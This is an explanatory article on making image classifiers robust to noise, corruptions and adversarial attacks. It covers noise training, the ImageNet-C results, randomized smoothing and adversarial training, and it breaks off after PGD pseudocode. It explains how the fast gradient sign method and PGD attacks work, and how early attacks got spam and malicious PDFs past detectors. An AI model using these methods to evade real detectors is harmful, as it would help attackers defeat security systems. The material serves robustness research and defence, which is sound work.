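# Training models to withstand input noise: what it gains, what it costs in accuracy, and whether it can be added later

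## What does noise in the input do to a trained model?

Robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when something disturbs its input. The disturbance may be accidental, such as camera grain in poor light, or deliberate, made by someone who wants the model to fail. Models trained in the ordinary way often tolerate a good deal of random noise but lose accuracy in fog or blur, and fail almost completely against changes that an attacker has computed to fool them, even when people would not notice those changes. The usual remedy, training the model on disturbed inputs, tends to reduce its accuracy on undisturbed ones. Much of the research concerns image classification, because it is easy to alter an image by small, measured amounts and check at a glance that it still shows the same thing.

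### Classifiers and their gradients

A classifier takes an input and returns one score for each class it has learned. A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, with three brightness values per pixel, so an image 32 pixels wide and 32 high is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The classifier combines these numbers using its weights, which are adjustable numbers. Its answer is the class with the highest score.

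Training sets the model's weights. For each training image, a loss function turns the scores into a single number, which is small when the correct class scores well above the others and large when it scores below another class. The most common loss function, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities and takes −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The loss is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The training program then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss would change with each weight, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

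We can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image while holding the weights fixed. This gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one brightness value increases. Someone who wants the model to make a mistake can use the list to choose which values to brighten and which to darken.

### Random noise, common corruptions and attacks

A perturbation is a change δ added to an input x, so that the model receives x + δ. Random noise is drawn from a probability distribution that does not depend on the model. Most experiments use Gaussian noise, whose values follow a bell curve. Common corruptions are the kinds of damage that images undergo in ordinary use. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known collection of them, ImageNet-C, which has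 fifteen types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage at five levels of severity. Its list includes Gaussian noise, so the distinction between random noise and corruption is partly a matter of convenience. An adversarial perturbation is chosen, within a size limit, to make a particular model err.

The measure of robustness also depends on the kind of perturbation. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over the corruptions a model is likely to meet, and adversarial robustness as worst-case accuracy over all small perturbations. If one of a thousand equally likely disturbances of a photograph fools the model, it scores 99.9% on that photograph by the average measure and zero by the worst-case measure.

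Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, two landmark image networks, the error on clean ImageNet pictures fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and the average error on corrupted pictures fell to roughly three quarters of AlexNet's. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no change in how much accuracy a network lost when pictures were corrupted. The newer networks did better on corrupted pictures mainly because they did better on all pictures. Larger models are not always more robust either. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) finds that transformers, the newer architecture, are generally more robust than ResNets, but that larger models in the CLIP family are generally less robust than smaller ones.

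### Norms and budgets

Researchers mostly measure the size of a perturbation δ in one of two ways. The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the size of the largest change to any single coordinate. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the attacker's perturbation may have.

Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets an attacker change every brightness value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. On an image of 3,072 numbers, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change every value by a little over two steps, or change a single value by half the range. An ℓ∞ perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so a budget can't be interpreted without knowing its norm.

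The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what an attacker knows, what they may change, and by how much. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the model including its weights, from black-box attackers, who can do little more than submit inputs and look at the answers. The white-box case is less realistic, but researchers use it because it tests a model against the worst adversary. Recent black-box methods still typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

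### Why a model can survive noise and fail under attack

The simplest classifier computes one score, s = w·x + b, where w·x means w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d. It outputs "cat" if s is positive and "dog" if s is negative. Adding a perturbation δ to the input x changes the score by w·δ.

Let δ be random noise, independent across coordinates, each with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The terms wᵢδᵢ are about equally often positive and negative, so they mostly cancel when added. Variances of independent terms add, so the shift wᵀδ has variance σ²(w₁² + … + w_d²) and typical size σ‖w‖₂.

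An attacker who knows w and may change each coordinate by at most ε can lower the score by subtracting ε wherever the weight is positive and adding ε wherever it is negative. Every change then lowers the score, so none cancel, and the total drop is ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), or ε‖w‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This is the largest drop possible under that limit.

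When σ equals ε, the attacker's advantage is the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. This ratio is largest when all d weights have the same size m. Then ‖w‖₁ is dm, ‖w‖₂ is m√d, and the ratio is √d, or about 55 for 3,072 inputs. If the weights follow a bell curve, the ratio is about 44. If the classifier relies on a single pixel, the ratio is 1 and the attacker has no advantage.

If every weight is +0.01 or −0.01 and a picture of a cat scores 0.5, random noise with σ = 8/255 typically moves the score by 0.017. Changing the answer would take a 29-standard-deviation event. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can move the score by 0.96, and needs to change each value by only a little over 4/255 to bring it to zero. For random noise to typically move the score by 0.5, σ would have to be 0.9, nearly the whole brightness range, which would make the cat unrecognizable.

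In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed this linear account and tested it on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. That is a large perturbation, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them.

A deep network's loss J is approximately linear over short distances, even though the network is not: J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + δ·∇J, where the input gradient ∇J replaces w. Under this approximation, the loss increases most when δ = ε sign(∇J), by about ε‖∇J‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues called this way of choosing δ the fast gradient sign method. At the same budget of 0.25, it made a small deep network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers.

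*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that the √d rule for linear classifiers also holds for nonlinear ones, provided the decision boundary is flat enough near the image. The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the classifier's answer changes. If an image lies at ℓ2 distance r from this boundary, an attacker needs a perturbation of length r to change the answer, while a perturbation in a random direction must be about √d times as long. For images of ImageNet size, √d is close to 400.

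They also studied partly random noise, where the attacker may search only within m randomly chosen directions. The noise must then have a length of about r√(d/m) to change the model's answer. On four networks, with m ranging from d down to d/100, the measured lengths averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. When m is d/100, the required length is only 10r, which may still be too small a change to see. An attacker therefore needs control over only a small fraction of the directions to do harm, and a model's stability under random noise is poor evidence of how it will behave under attack.

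### How researchers found adversarial examples

The problem is older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen edits could get spam past a linear filter while leaving the message readable. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon after. In 2013, two groups independently introduced the general method, which uses gradients to search for such changes.

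In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors that judge PDF files by how often about a hundred keywords occur. Removing a keyword could break the file, so the attack only added them. Five to ten additions got almost every malicious file past a linear detector, mostly by raising the count with the largest weight. Attackers who did not know the detector, and trained a substitute on 100 files, did only slightly worse. The search at first stalled on neural networks because their gradient was almost zero over wide regions, which made them look much harder to evade than they were. Adding a term that drew the search towards typical harmless files got it moving again.

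The other group studied deep image networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong answer. They found one for every image they tried and called the results "adversarial examples". In their best-known illustration, AlexNet labels a series of altered pictures "ostrich", though each looks the same as the original. On one small digit classifier, random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. Adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.058, measured in the same way, caused a 100% error rate.

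More surprisingly, perturbations computed for a second, larger network made the first one err on 20.3% of images, even though they were smaller than the Gaussian noise that had not harmed it. Keeping a model secret therefore protects it less than one might hope, because an attacker can compute perturbations on a substitute model and use them against the secret one.

### Measuring accuracy under attack

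Clean accuracy is the share of undisturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Leaving the image unchanged counts as one of these perturbations, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable even for single-layer networks. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. A stronger attack might cause more errors, so the measured share is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

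Most of the numbers come from three image collections. CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 pixel colour pictures in ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size in a hundred classes, which makes it harder to classify. ImageNet has larger photographs and, in its usual form, a thousand classes.

Weak attacks were a serious problem for years. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps along the input gradient and pulls the perturbation back inside the budget after each one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two ways it fails. First, its step size is fixed, and a bad choice makes the search ineffective. Second, when a model is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, so the attack stalls much as the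 early PDF attacks did. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant can therefore make it look robust without changing any of its answers.

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress slows, and one of these replaces cross-entropy with a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and the last, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on over 50 published models. A version that needs slightly more computation gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and the standard version lowered the figure by more than 10% for 13 models. They offer AutoAttack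 as a minimum test, and a defence that passes it can still fall to an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on all models with the same budgets, which are 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 on the two CIFAR sets and 4/255 in ℓ∞ on ImageNet. It separately ranks models on common corruptions by average accuracy. Each entry gives both clean and robust accuracy. For example, the leading CIFAR-10 model that Croce and colleagues list has a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.58%, which a further attack lowered to 66.56%.

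The RobustBench leaderboard excludes models that have zero input gradients, act at random, or run an optimisation loop before they answer, because such designs often defeat the standard attacks without making the model much safer. This rules out many defences that clean up the input. *VanillaBench* (2026), which calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind, notes that it also lists no standard models, meaning those trained without any defence. The 92.23% above therefore does not show how much the defence reduced accuracy; measuring that requires a comparable standard model.

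## How does training on random noise help, and against which noise?

The simplest way to prepare a model for noisy inputs is to train it on them. In noise training, the training program adds random noise to an image, keeps the correct label, and adjusts the weights as usual. It draws new noise each time an image is reused, so the model can't memorize the noise. To do well in training, the model must give the right answer for most noisy versions of each image.

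### Noise as a penalty on the weights

For linear regression we can work out exactly what this does. The model predicts a number, w·x, and its error on an example with target t is (w·x − t)². Now add noise ξ to the input, independent across coordinates, with mean zero and variance σ². The error becomes

(w·x − t + w·ξ)² = (w·x − t)² + 2(w·x − t)(w·ξ) + (w·ξ)².

When we average over the noise, the middle term disappears, because w·ξ has mean zero. The last term averages σ²(w₁² + … + w_d²), the same variance that governs how far random noise shifts a linear classifier's score. The average error on noisy inputs is therefore

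(w·x − t)² + σ²‖w‖₂².

Training on noisy inputs amounts to training on clean inputs with an added penalty for large weights. Statisticians call regression with this penalty ridge regression. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) points out that for linear regression the two kinds of training are exactly equivalent, however much noise we add.

In a simple example, the input x has mean zero and variance 1, and the target equals x. The model predicts wx, so its average squared error on clean inputs is (w − 1)². Training without noise gives w = 1. With noise of variance 0.25 added to the input, training minimises (w − 1)² + 0.25w², whose derivative, 2(w − 1) + 0.5w, is zero at w = 0.8. Changing w from 1 to 0.8 raises the clean error from 0 to 0.04 but lowers the error on noisy inputs from 0.25 to 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.20.

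The slope is smaller because a high reading probably overstates x. If x follows a bell curve, a noisy reading of 2 is more likely to come from a smaller value that the noise pushed up than from a larger value that it pushed down, because larger values are rarer. The best guess is therefore 1.6. Clean readings need no such correction, but the model has to use the same slope for both. For noise of variance σ², the best slope is 1/(1 + σ²), so more noise means a smaller slope and a larger error on clean readings.

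The penalty also changes how a model spreads its weight among its inputs. Suppose two pixels both carry the value x. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 predict clean inputs perfectly, but putting all the weight on one pixel gives ‖w‖₂² = 1, while splitting it equally gives 0.5. Noise training favours the equal split, which averages the noise of the two pixels. An attacker who can change each pixel by ε can shift the prediction by the same amount in both cases, because ‖w‖₁ is 1 in both.

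Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the result to neural networks. If y(x) is the network's output, a Taylor expansion of y(x + ξ) gives two extra terms of order σ². One is the sum of the squared derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs. The other multiplies the output's curvature by the remaining error, y − t. Bishop showed that the curvature term drops out at the minimum: there the output already matches the average target for each x, up to a correction of order σ², so the remaining errors average to almost nothing. What is left is the penalty

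σ² × [(∂y/∂x₁)² + … + (∂y/∂x_d)²].

In a linear model the derivatives are the weights, so the penalty is again σ²‖w‖₂². In a network, the penalty flattens the output around the training examples. Bishop's argument assumes plenty of data, a flexible network and, above all, small noise. Image researchers often use noise strong enough to make a picture hard to recognise, and the formula is then at best a guide.

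The penalty also depends on the kind of noise. Impulse noise, or salt-and-pepper noise, turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. Its average effect is not zero, because it pulls every pixel towards mid-grey. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, show that this adds a term that depends directly on the gradient of the loss and is strongest for the brightest and darkest pixels. Gaussian noise has no such term.

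### From one noise to another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested whether training on one kind of noise helps with another. They sorted part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and truck, and trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several kinds of distorted image. For most of the distortions they also had results from people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Where they could be compared, each network beat the people on the distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did little better than guessing on uniform noise, in which each pixel shifts by a random amount within fixed bounds. The same was true of a network trained on uniform noise and tested on salt-and-pepper noise.

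Training on more kinds of distortion did not fix this. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on every distortion except one, leaving out uniform noise for one network and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Each network did well on the eight distortions it was trained on, but its accuracy on the missing noise was between 11% and 14%. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained specifically on that noise scored above 70%.

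This was a severe test because the uniform noise was strong and was always combined with greyscale conversion and a reduction in contrast to 30%. Results are more encouraging for milder noise and more ordinary test corruptions, and most of that evidence comes from ImageNet-C.

Hendrycks and Dietterich score a model on each of the fifteen corruptions by adding up its error rates over the five levels of severity and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet. The mean corruption error is the average of these fifteen ratios, written as a percentage. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the harder corruptions from dominating the average. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.7. Many later papers report average accuracy instead.

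Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions, because the benchmark should measure how well a model handles corruptions it was not trained on. Noise training partly conflicts with this advice, because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions and two others, shot noise (caused by light arriving as discrete photons) and impulse noise, are similar to it. The other twelve corruptions give a fairer measure of what noise training achieves.

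In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. They tuned the noise's standard deviation, σ, and found that about 0.5, half the brightness range, worked best. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, and accuracy on its twelve non-noise corruptions rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

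The benefit of training on Gaussian noise does carry over to other kinds of damage, but it is less than half as large. Earlier attempts had found almost no such benefit. Rusak and colleagues point to differences in method. One earlier group had trained a different network from scratch, varied σ from picture to picture, and included no clean pictures. Rusak and colleagues found that some of these differences matter. When they drew σ from the five levels that ImageNet-C uses, the network became more specialized in the test noise. Its accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 58% to 67%, but its accuracy on the non-noise corruptions fell from 47.1% to 45.2%. Training from scratch with noise also gave worse results than continuing to train the finished network.

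In a further experiment, a small second network learned to generate noise, pixel by pixel and at a fixed overall size, that raised the classifier's loss as much as possible, while the classifier trained to withstand it. The Gaussian noise needed to change a typical answer had an ℓ2 length of 39 for the standard network, 75 after Gaussian noise training and 137 after training against the generator. Yet accuracy on non-noise corruptions such as fog, blur and snow rose only from 47.1% to 47.7%, which suggests that past a certain point, more noise tolerance barely helps with them.

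Training on Gaussian noise also does little against attackers. It raised accuracy from 18.1% to 28.1% under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.001, which is about a quarter of one brightness step. RobustBench allows attackers on ImageNet a budget nearly sixteen times as large.

### Why it helps with grain and can hurt in fog

The average over twelve corruptions hides some losses. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tried to explain these losses using spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and form its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves carry edges, texture and grain.

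Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies, so it obscures fine detail but barely affects broad shapes. A network trained on noisy images learns to ignore fine detail and rely on coarse structure. This helps when the damage is fine-grained, as with sensor noise or pixelation. But fog and loss of contrast mostly alter the coarse structure that the network now relies on.

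The table shows percent accuracy before and after noise training in three experiments. Yin and colleagues varied the noise level from image to image, up to σ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet.

| Test images | CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues | ImageNet, Yin and colleagues | ImageNet, Rusak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 → 94 | 76 → 74 | 76 → 76 |
| Shot noise | 68 → 92 | 43 → 68 | 27 → 59 |
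| Glass blur | 57 → 80 | 42 → 52 | 27 → 38 |
| Pixelation | 73 → 90 | 58 → 62 | 45 → 55 |
| JPEG compression | 80 → 91 | 66 → 70 | 53 → 62 |
| Brightness | 95 → 92 | 70 → 67 | 68 → 68 |
| Fog | 90 → 72 | 57 → 47 | 46 → 44 |
| Low contrast | 82 → 57 | 44 → 36 | 39 → 39 |

The two ImageNet columns start from different levels partly because Yin and colleagues corrupted the images in memory, while Rusak and colleagues used the published ImageNet-C files, which had also been JPEG-compressed. All three experiments show the same pattern, but Rusak and colleagues lost only two points on fog and none on contrast. A likely reason is that they kept half of every batch clean, though no experiment tests this separately.

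Yin and colleagues tested the explanation with noise of a fixed ℓ2 length, confined to a narrow band of frequencies. When the band covered only the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one. At high frequencies, the noise-trained network was far better. They also trained a network without noise, behind a filter that removes fine detail, and got a similar pattern. Accuracy rose from 57% to 88% on glass blur, but fell from 90% to 82% in fog and from 82% to 69% on low contrast.

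The same paper suggests that clean accuracy falls because the network learns to ignore fine detail that helps identify what a picture shows. Networks that saw only the fine detail of ImageNet pictures, in images that look almost blank to us, still classified more than half of them correctly.

Training on low-frequency noise did not help a network in fog, even though fog is also a low-frequency corruption. Yin and colleagues built "fog noise", random noise with the same strength at each frequency as the fog corruption, and trained a CIFAR-10 network on it. The network became more resistant to low-frequency waves added one at a time, but its accuracy in fog fell at every severity, from 96% to 91% in the lightest fog and from 74% to 46% in the densest. The researchers suggest that a network can ignore fine detail but not the coarse structure that holds most of a picture's content.

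Training on varied image transformations worked better than training on noise. AutoAugment is a set of transformations that an automatic search had selected for clean accuracy. Even after Yin and colleagues removed the transformations that alter brightness and contrast, AutoAugment raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures from 77% to 86%, against 83% for noise training. It did worse than standard training only on pixelation, and clean accuracy rose slightly. Yin and colleagues also trained networks on all the available corruptions but one, and accuracy on the missing corruption was between 85% and 95%. This seems to contradict what Geirhos and colleagues found, but these corruptions were milder and many of them closely resemble others on the list. For example, a network that had never seen impulse noise had still trained on shot noise and speckle noise.

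### Noise and recent models

Noise still lowers the accuracy of newer networks, including ones whose initial training was much broader. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) tests a CLIP vision transformer on a hundred of ImageNet's classes. With conventional training, its accuracy is 89.5% on clean pictures, 87.9% on blurred ones and 84.8% on ones with altered contrast, but 72.8% under Gaussian noise. The paper's own training method raises accuracy to 76.7% on the noisy pictures and 92.7% on the clean ones, so the gap between them shrinks only from 16.7 to 16.0 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich found much the same when they compared older networks. *SwordBench* (2026) tests 19 corruptions, the original fifteen and four extra ones, and finds that only Gaussian and shot noise consistently lower accuracy across several pretrained networks.

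Adding altered pictures to the training set is still the main remedy for corruptions, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). Noise is now usually one of several kinds of alteration used. For instance, *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) compares its method with many others, including patches of random noise. It follows the rule against training on any type of noise that appears in its tests.

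Wiemann and colleagues give the best recent evidence that noise training need not reduce clean accuracy. They train on clean pictures for several epochs (passes through the training data), then on noisy pictures for one, and repeat. They also scale down the weight changes during noisy epochs so that these don't undo what the network has learned. On CIFAR-100, their method with Gaussian noise lowered the clean error from 25.7% to 24.9% and the mean corruption error from 52.6 to 47.5. The error on corruptions other than noise also fell, from 47.1 to 43.2. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, the clean error fell from 20.1% to 19.5% and the corruption error from 69.5 to 66.1. For the convolutional ResNet-50, impulse noise worked better than Gaussian noise.

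The gains in clean accuracy are small, about twice the statistical uncertainty on CIFAR-100, and the ResNet-50 on ImageNet started from a corruption error of 89.1, much worse than the 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich measured. When Wiemann and colleagues let the noisy epochs change the weights five times as much, the corruption error on CIFAR-100 fell further, from 47.5 to 43.5, but the clean error rose from 24.9% to 26.9%, above that of the network without noise. A little noise helps limit overfitting, but beyond that, greater robustness comes with lower clean accuracy. AugMix, which blends several chains of image transformations, reduced the corruption error much more by itself, to 36.9, and adding Gaussian noise reduced it to 35.3.

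### Randomized smoothing

All these figures are averages over random or natural damage. Noise training alone gives no guarantee about any particular picture, and none against an attacker, but randomized smoothing uses it to provide such a guarantee. Earlier researchers proposed the method and proved weaker guarantees. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) then proved the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise, given only how often the classifier returns each class under that noise.

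The first step is to train a classifier on pictures with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. To classify a new picture, the system makes many copies, adds fresh noise with the same σ to each, runs them through the classifier and returns the most common answer. The defended model is this whole voting procedure, not the classifier alone.

The last step is to certify the answer, which means proving that no small perturbation can change it. Cohen and colleagues first run 100 noisy copies to pick out the likely winner. Then they run 100,000 more, count how many give that answer, and compute a cautious lower estimate p of its true share, with at most a 0.1% chance of setting it too high. If p is above one half, the vote stays the same for every perturbation whose ℓ2 length is less than

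R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, that has a share p of the area to its left. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64. At p = 0.99 the radius is 1.16, and when p is just above one half it is close to zero.

Suppose that 90% of the noisy copies of x are labelled "cat". An attacker who moves x by δ moves the whole cloud of copies by δ. Among all classifiers that label 90% of the original cloud "cat", the share of "cat" labels falls most for one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its boundary lies 1.28σ from x, so "cat" remains the majority label until the attacker has moved the picture by 1.28σ. Every other such classifier withstands a move at least as large. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works inside, because the certificate needs only p. *Should We Pay This Much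 for Robustness?* (2026) also relies on this property.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that stability under random noise is poor evidence of safety under attack. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 194. If the classifier gives the same answer under this noise 90% of the time, its vote is certified against perturbations of length up to 0.64, some 300 times shorter than the noise. The factor of √d that separates random noise from an attack still applies, so smoothing has to make the classifier work under very large noise to guarantee its vote against tiny changes.

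That lowers accuracy substantially. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 76% of clean ImageNet pictures right. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results for the same architecture. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the vote classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one shown.

| σ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy cost, in points | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
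| 0.25 | 67% | 9 | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 19 | 37% at radius 1.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 32 | 12% at radius 3.0 |

Cohen and colleagues used 500 test pictures, so each percentage could easily be off by two points, but the trend is far larger. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that too little noise gives a weak certificate, while too much destroys the information that tells the classes apart. A small σ also limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies agree, p is only about 0.99993 and the radius can't exceed 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25.

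Noise training is essential in practice, although the theorem does not require it. Images with strong noise look nothing like ordinary ones, so a standard model can't be expected to classify them correctly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply without noise training, so smoothing is of limited use for a model that has already had standard training.

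Certification is also slow, taking 110 seconds for one ImageNet picture on a 2018 graphics card. Voting without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies and gave 65% accuracy at σ = 0.25. The system declined to answer when the vote was too close, which happened for 12% of pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by altering a picture so that the vote is nearly tied and the system gives no answer.

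The count must include every noisy copy. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) considers a system that discards nine out of ten copies as unsuitable before the vote. If 90% of the rest agree, the usual formula with σ = 0.5 would again give a radius of 0.64. But the winning answer came from only 9% of all the copies, and the proof relies on that 9%. The 0.64 guarantee may therefore be false, and a valid one needs a separate calculation.

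Even a sound certificate covers only perturbations within a set size, measured in a particular norm. Gaussian noise gives certificates for the ℓ2 norm, and other kinds of noise suit other norms. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 picture by 4/255, the usual ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet, produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 6.1. That is twice the largest radius in the table, and only 12% of pictures had a certificate at that radius.

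## How does adversarial training work, and how much protection does it give?

Noise training does little against attackers because a random perturbation almost never points in a harmful direction. Adversarial training instead computes perturbations that fool the current model and trains the model on them. Unlike randomized smoothing, adversarial training gives no certificate, so researchers have to measure the protection by attacking the finished model.

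### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as

min_θ E [ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where E is the average over images x and their labels y. The maximum over δ is an attack. It holds the weights fixed and looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The minimum over θ is ordinary training on the images that this attack produces. The training program attacks a batch of images, updates the weights once, and then attacks the next batch from scratch, since perturbations computed for the old weights may no longer fool the new ones.

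The weight update treats the perturbation δ as a constant, although the worst δ depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and δ truly maximizes it within the budget. Small allowed shifts in δ then can't raise the loss to first order, so the gradient only needs to include the weights' direct effect on the loss. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, because their loss has kinks and attacks find only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training.

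For a linear classifier we can solve the attack exactly. Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let m = y(w·x + b) be the margin, which is positive when the answer is right. The cross-entropy loss is then log(1 + e^(−m)). An attacker can lower any margin by ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training minimises the average of

log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − m)).

Noise training penalises the squares of the weights, while adversarial training penalises their absolute values. The difference matters when a picture holds many faint clues. Suppose one pixel carries a clue of strength 1 and a hundred others each carry a clue of strength 0.1. A weight of 1 on the strong pixel adds 1 to the score, and so does a weight of 0.1 on each of the faint ones. Both choices have ‖w‖₂ = 1, so random noise disturbs them equally. But ‖w‖₁ is 1 for the strong pixel and 10 for the faint ones. An attacker who can change each pixel by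 up to ε = 0.1 can therefore cut the strong pixel's contribution from 1 to 0.9 and the faint pixels' combined contribution from 1 to 0. As a result, adversarial training moves weight towards the strong clue.

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that this penalty sits inside the loss, so it shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If the attack lowers the margin by 1, the loss rises from 0.127 to 0.313 at a margin of 2, but only from 0.0003 to 0.0009 at a margin of 8. An ordinary ℓ1 penalty is added to the loss instead, so it does not shrink as confidence grows. On handwritten digits, adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25, while an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network with over 5% error on the training set.

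### Training on a one-step attack

Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one extra gradient, to make adversarial training affordable. Their loss gave equal weight to the clean image and the attacked one:

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓL), y).

At ε = 0.25, adversarial training cut the error rate under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. In a larger version of the network, it also lowered the error rate on clean inputs from 1.14% to 0.78%. When the trained network misclassified an attacked input, its average confidence was still 81%.

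They also trained two networks on random perturbations of the same maximum size. The error rate under attack was 86.2% for the network trained with every pixel shifted by +ε or −ε at random, and 90.4% for the one trained with uniform noise. The protection from adversarial training therefore came from the direction of the perturbations, not their size.

But Goodfellow and colleagues measured the 17.9% with the same attack they had used in training, and a stronger attack might have fooled the network far more often. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on large perturbations computed in one step, the networks had no resistance to attacks that took several steps.

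### Projected gradient descent

A single step of length ε finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is nearly linear over the whole range that the budget allows. PGD takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The full training procedure, with K attack steps of size α, is:

```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    δ ← random values between −ε and +ε
    repeat K times:
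        g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
        clip δ to the range −ε to +ε
        clip x + δ to the valid brightness range
    update θ to lower L(θ, x + δ, y)
```

With K = 1, α = ε and no random start, the attack is the fast gradient sign method. The "projection" is the clipping.

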